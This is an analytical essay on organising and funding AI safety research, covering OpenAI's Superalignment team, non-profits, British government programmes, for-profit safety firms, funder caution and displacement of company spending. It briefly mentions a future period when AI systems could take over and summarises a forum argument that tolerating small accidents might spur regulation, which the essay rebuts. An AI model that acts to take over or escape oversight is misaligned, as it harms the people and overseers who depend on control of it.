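OpenAI has tried a protected unit inside a company. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team published a study of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

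Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have become less valuable over time, because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing power had doubled every year, the team's share would have shrunk from 20% to 1.25% in four years.

The episode fits the idea that a firm can't commit to leaving researchers alone, but it is a single, unusual case. Sutskever, the team's leader, had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The team might have lasted longer if he had not fallen out with Altman, who controlled its resources. A separate organisation would have been safer from that quarrel.

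Non-profits have taken on some of the work that companies seem least interested in. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works mainly on theory and needs few chips. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, aims to build an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. *Have we already lost?* listed both approaches among its disappointments in April 2026, when LawZero was less than a year old and the Alignment Research Center was about five years old.

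A government doesn't need its money back, so it can fund research that no customer would buy. Two British government programmes fund outside research. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme belongs to ARIA, an agency that borrowed DARPA's practice of giving programme directors a lot of control. The programme aims to develop a safer design that uses mathematical models and proofs to check what an AI system may do.

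For-profit safety companies have access to far more money than non-profits. One estimate put venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and a single AI research start-up raised $180 million in one round. Supporters of such companies argue that a non-profit can spend years on work that impresses funders but helps nobody, while a company soon finds out whether anyone wants its product. This feedback is useful for tools that monitor AI systems or block attacks on them. It is much less useful for a theory that might take ten years to develop, because a lack of customers after two years is no evidence about whether the theory is right.

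*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, an online proposal, calls for government-funded companies that would build safeguards but never advanced AI, and so would not need customers. But most of the proposed work, such as secure test environments and monitoring systems, is fairly dependable engineering, so these companies would do little about a shortage of risky research. They would also have to compete with AI companies for scarce researchers, a drawback noted in the proposal.

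| Form | Money | Access to the most capable models | What could cut the work short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a company (Superalignment) | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, reportedly never delivered | Direct | Executives change their priorities |
| Theory non-profit (Alignment Research Center) | Grants | Little needed | Donors lose patience |
| Non-profit that builds AI (LawZero) | About $30 million at launch | Depends on AI companies | The money runs out before the system works |
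| Government grants (Alignment Project) | £15 million at launch | Varies by project | Grants end or ministers change |
| Government programme (Safeguarded AI) | £59 million | Little needed for the mathematics | The agency redirects the money |
| For-profit company | Venture capital and sales | Often through customers | Investors want revenue sooner |

The form of organisation that would have had the most computing power and the best access lasted ten months. The other forms are harder for an AI company to close, but they cannot study a company's newest model without that company's consent.

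### Research without the newest models

Much safety research needs more access to a model than a chat interface gives. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, required changing the model's internal activity, which an outsider with ordinary access can't do. Without this access, an outside group could spend two years on a method before learning that it fails on the models that matter.

Holmström's account of why firms merge suggests another disadvantage of separate organisations. Suppose an outside group could spend 1 on a tool that works only on one company's model and would be worth 1.6 to that company. Once the tool exists, the group can't sell it to anyone else, and the company can refuse to let the group use its model. If they split the value evenly, the group gets 0.8 and loses money, so it won't build the tool. A team inside the company would build it. The group could avoid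 this problem by signing a contract first, but that is difficult when nobody knows what the research will produce.

A donor can also pay the group's costs regardless of what the company offers, which is one reason to prefer non-profits. Many long shots don't need access at the start. A mathematician can work on agent foundations without a model, and researchers can test early ideas on models that anyone can download. The objection is strongest for work that depends on behaviour found only in the largest models. That work may still be better done inside a company.

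### Few funders, with worries of their own

A separate organisation has to please funders rather than a company's executives, and AI safety has few large funders. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in roughly six months, then collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. Organisations that had counted on more grants suddenly needed another funder.

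Funders may be cautious for the same reasons as companies. Grantmakers worry about their reputations, and a failed grant to an unknown researcher is easier to criticise than a failed grant to a famous laboratory. Tian and Wang saw the same worry among venture capitalists, and there is no obvious reason why grantmakers should be different.

The best evidence on funders' caution is the $40 million a year in mathematical grants mentioned earlier. That figure comes from a quick count by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest philanthropic funders. It covers only technical work aimed at stronger assurance of safety, by people who knew the field's literature well and were trying to reduce the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong aims. The grantmaker said the total was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends, and more than Coefficient Giving had spent on its two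 main calls for safety proposals in 2023 and 2024.

The figure comes from one person's memory, and Coefficient Giving had made many of the grants only in the previous few months and had not paid out all of the money. Mathematical work is also only one kind of ambitious research, and some of it may be fairly routine. The grantmaker did not claim the amount was enough, and said the organisation wanted to spend more.

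More funders would help if they made different mistakes. If each funder has a 30% chance of approving a good but unfamiliar proposal, and five funders decide independently, the proposal has an 83% chance of getting money. In a company with four layers of approval, by contrast, any one manager can stop a project. Bad proposals also get more chances when there are more funders. If each funder has a 5% chance of approving a bad one, at least one of the five will approve it 23% of the time. The benefit of having more funders shrinks if they all ask the same ten or twenty experts for advice.

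### Results that companies ignore

A safety method does no good if the companies building AI don't use it. They may find it too expensive, distrust work they didn't do themselves, or never hear about it. This is a serious drawback of separate organisations, because researchers inside a company can talk directly to the team that trains the model.

How much low adoption matters depends on the size of the payoff. Take the earlier project that costs 1 and has a 5% chance of producing a method worth 200 to society. If companies always adopted a successful method, the project would be worth 10 on average. If they adopted one in four, it would still be worth 2.5, and it would break even if they adopted one in ten. So an outside group can justify a long shot with a very large payoff even if companies probably won't adopt the result, but a modest improvement to existing methods needs a much higher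 chance of adoption.

An outside group can improve the odds that companies adopt its methods. It can publish everything, since it has no rivals, and one method could then help every company. Regulators can require a method more easily once it exists and companies can buy it. Researchers change jobs and take their ideas with them. But companies are most likely to adopt methods that also improve their products, and they already have good reasons to look for those themselves.

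### Paying for what companies would have done

In September 2026 a writer on an online forum argued that much outside safety work changes less than it seems to, because companies do safety work as long as it benefits them. If an outside group does some of that work, the companies can do less, and the total hardly changes.

Suppose a company has a list of possible safety projects. The first would save it 10, the second 9 and so on, and each costs 4.5, so the company will do the first six. If donors pay for the first two, the company does the next four, and the total is still six. If donors pay for the first eight, the company does none, so the donors have added only two. But if donors pay for a project that would save the company only 1, they add one project, because the company would not have done it.

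On this argument, donors should be wary of funding anything that an AI company might produce on its own within a few months. The writer thought this caution had become more important since the attack on Hugging Face, because companies now had stronger commercial reasons to prevent such accidents. Companies have little reason to fund ambitious attempts to solve the basic problem, methods for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty, or political campaigning. The writer most wanted donors to fund the last two.

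The writer's second argument is more controversial. Visible accidents serve as warnings that make companies, voters and governments take the danger more seriously, so safety work that prevents small accidents may reduce the pressure for later safety work. It might even do slight harm by delaying government action. The writer limited this argument to the period before AI systems can take over, after which preventing accidents becomes essential, but admitted not knowing when that period ends. That uncertainty is a good reason not to act on the argument, because a donor who gets the date wrong would withhold protection just when it was needed. The accidents would also hurt people in the meantime, and governments may not respond to them sensibly.

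The simpler argument about displaced spending doesn't depend on any of this. Its weak point is that it assumes outside work replaces a company's own work one for one. Outside research can also make a company's research more productive, in which case the company may do more of it. Studies in several European countries have generally found that public research grants to firms don't replace the firms' own spending, but giving a firm a grant is different from a non-profit giving its work away. Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies respond when outsiders do safety research for them.

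A company is keenest to use the research that it would have done anyway, so the objection about ignored results is weakest where the one about displaced spending is strongest. Suppose a company would adopt 90% of outside work on monitoring tools but would have done 80% of that work itself. A donor's money then has 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of its apparent effect. If the company would adopt 30% of the successes from more ambitious work and would have done only 5% of that work itself, the figure is 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5%. The ambitious work has the higher figure here, but it would have the lower one if the company adopted fewer than about 19% of the successes. A donor choosing between the two has to estimate how much of each the company would adopt and how much it would have done itself, as well as the chance that the ambitious work succeeds.
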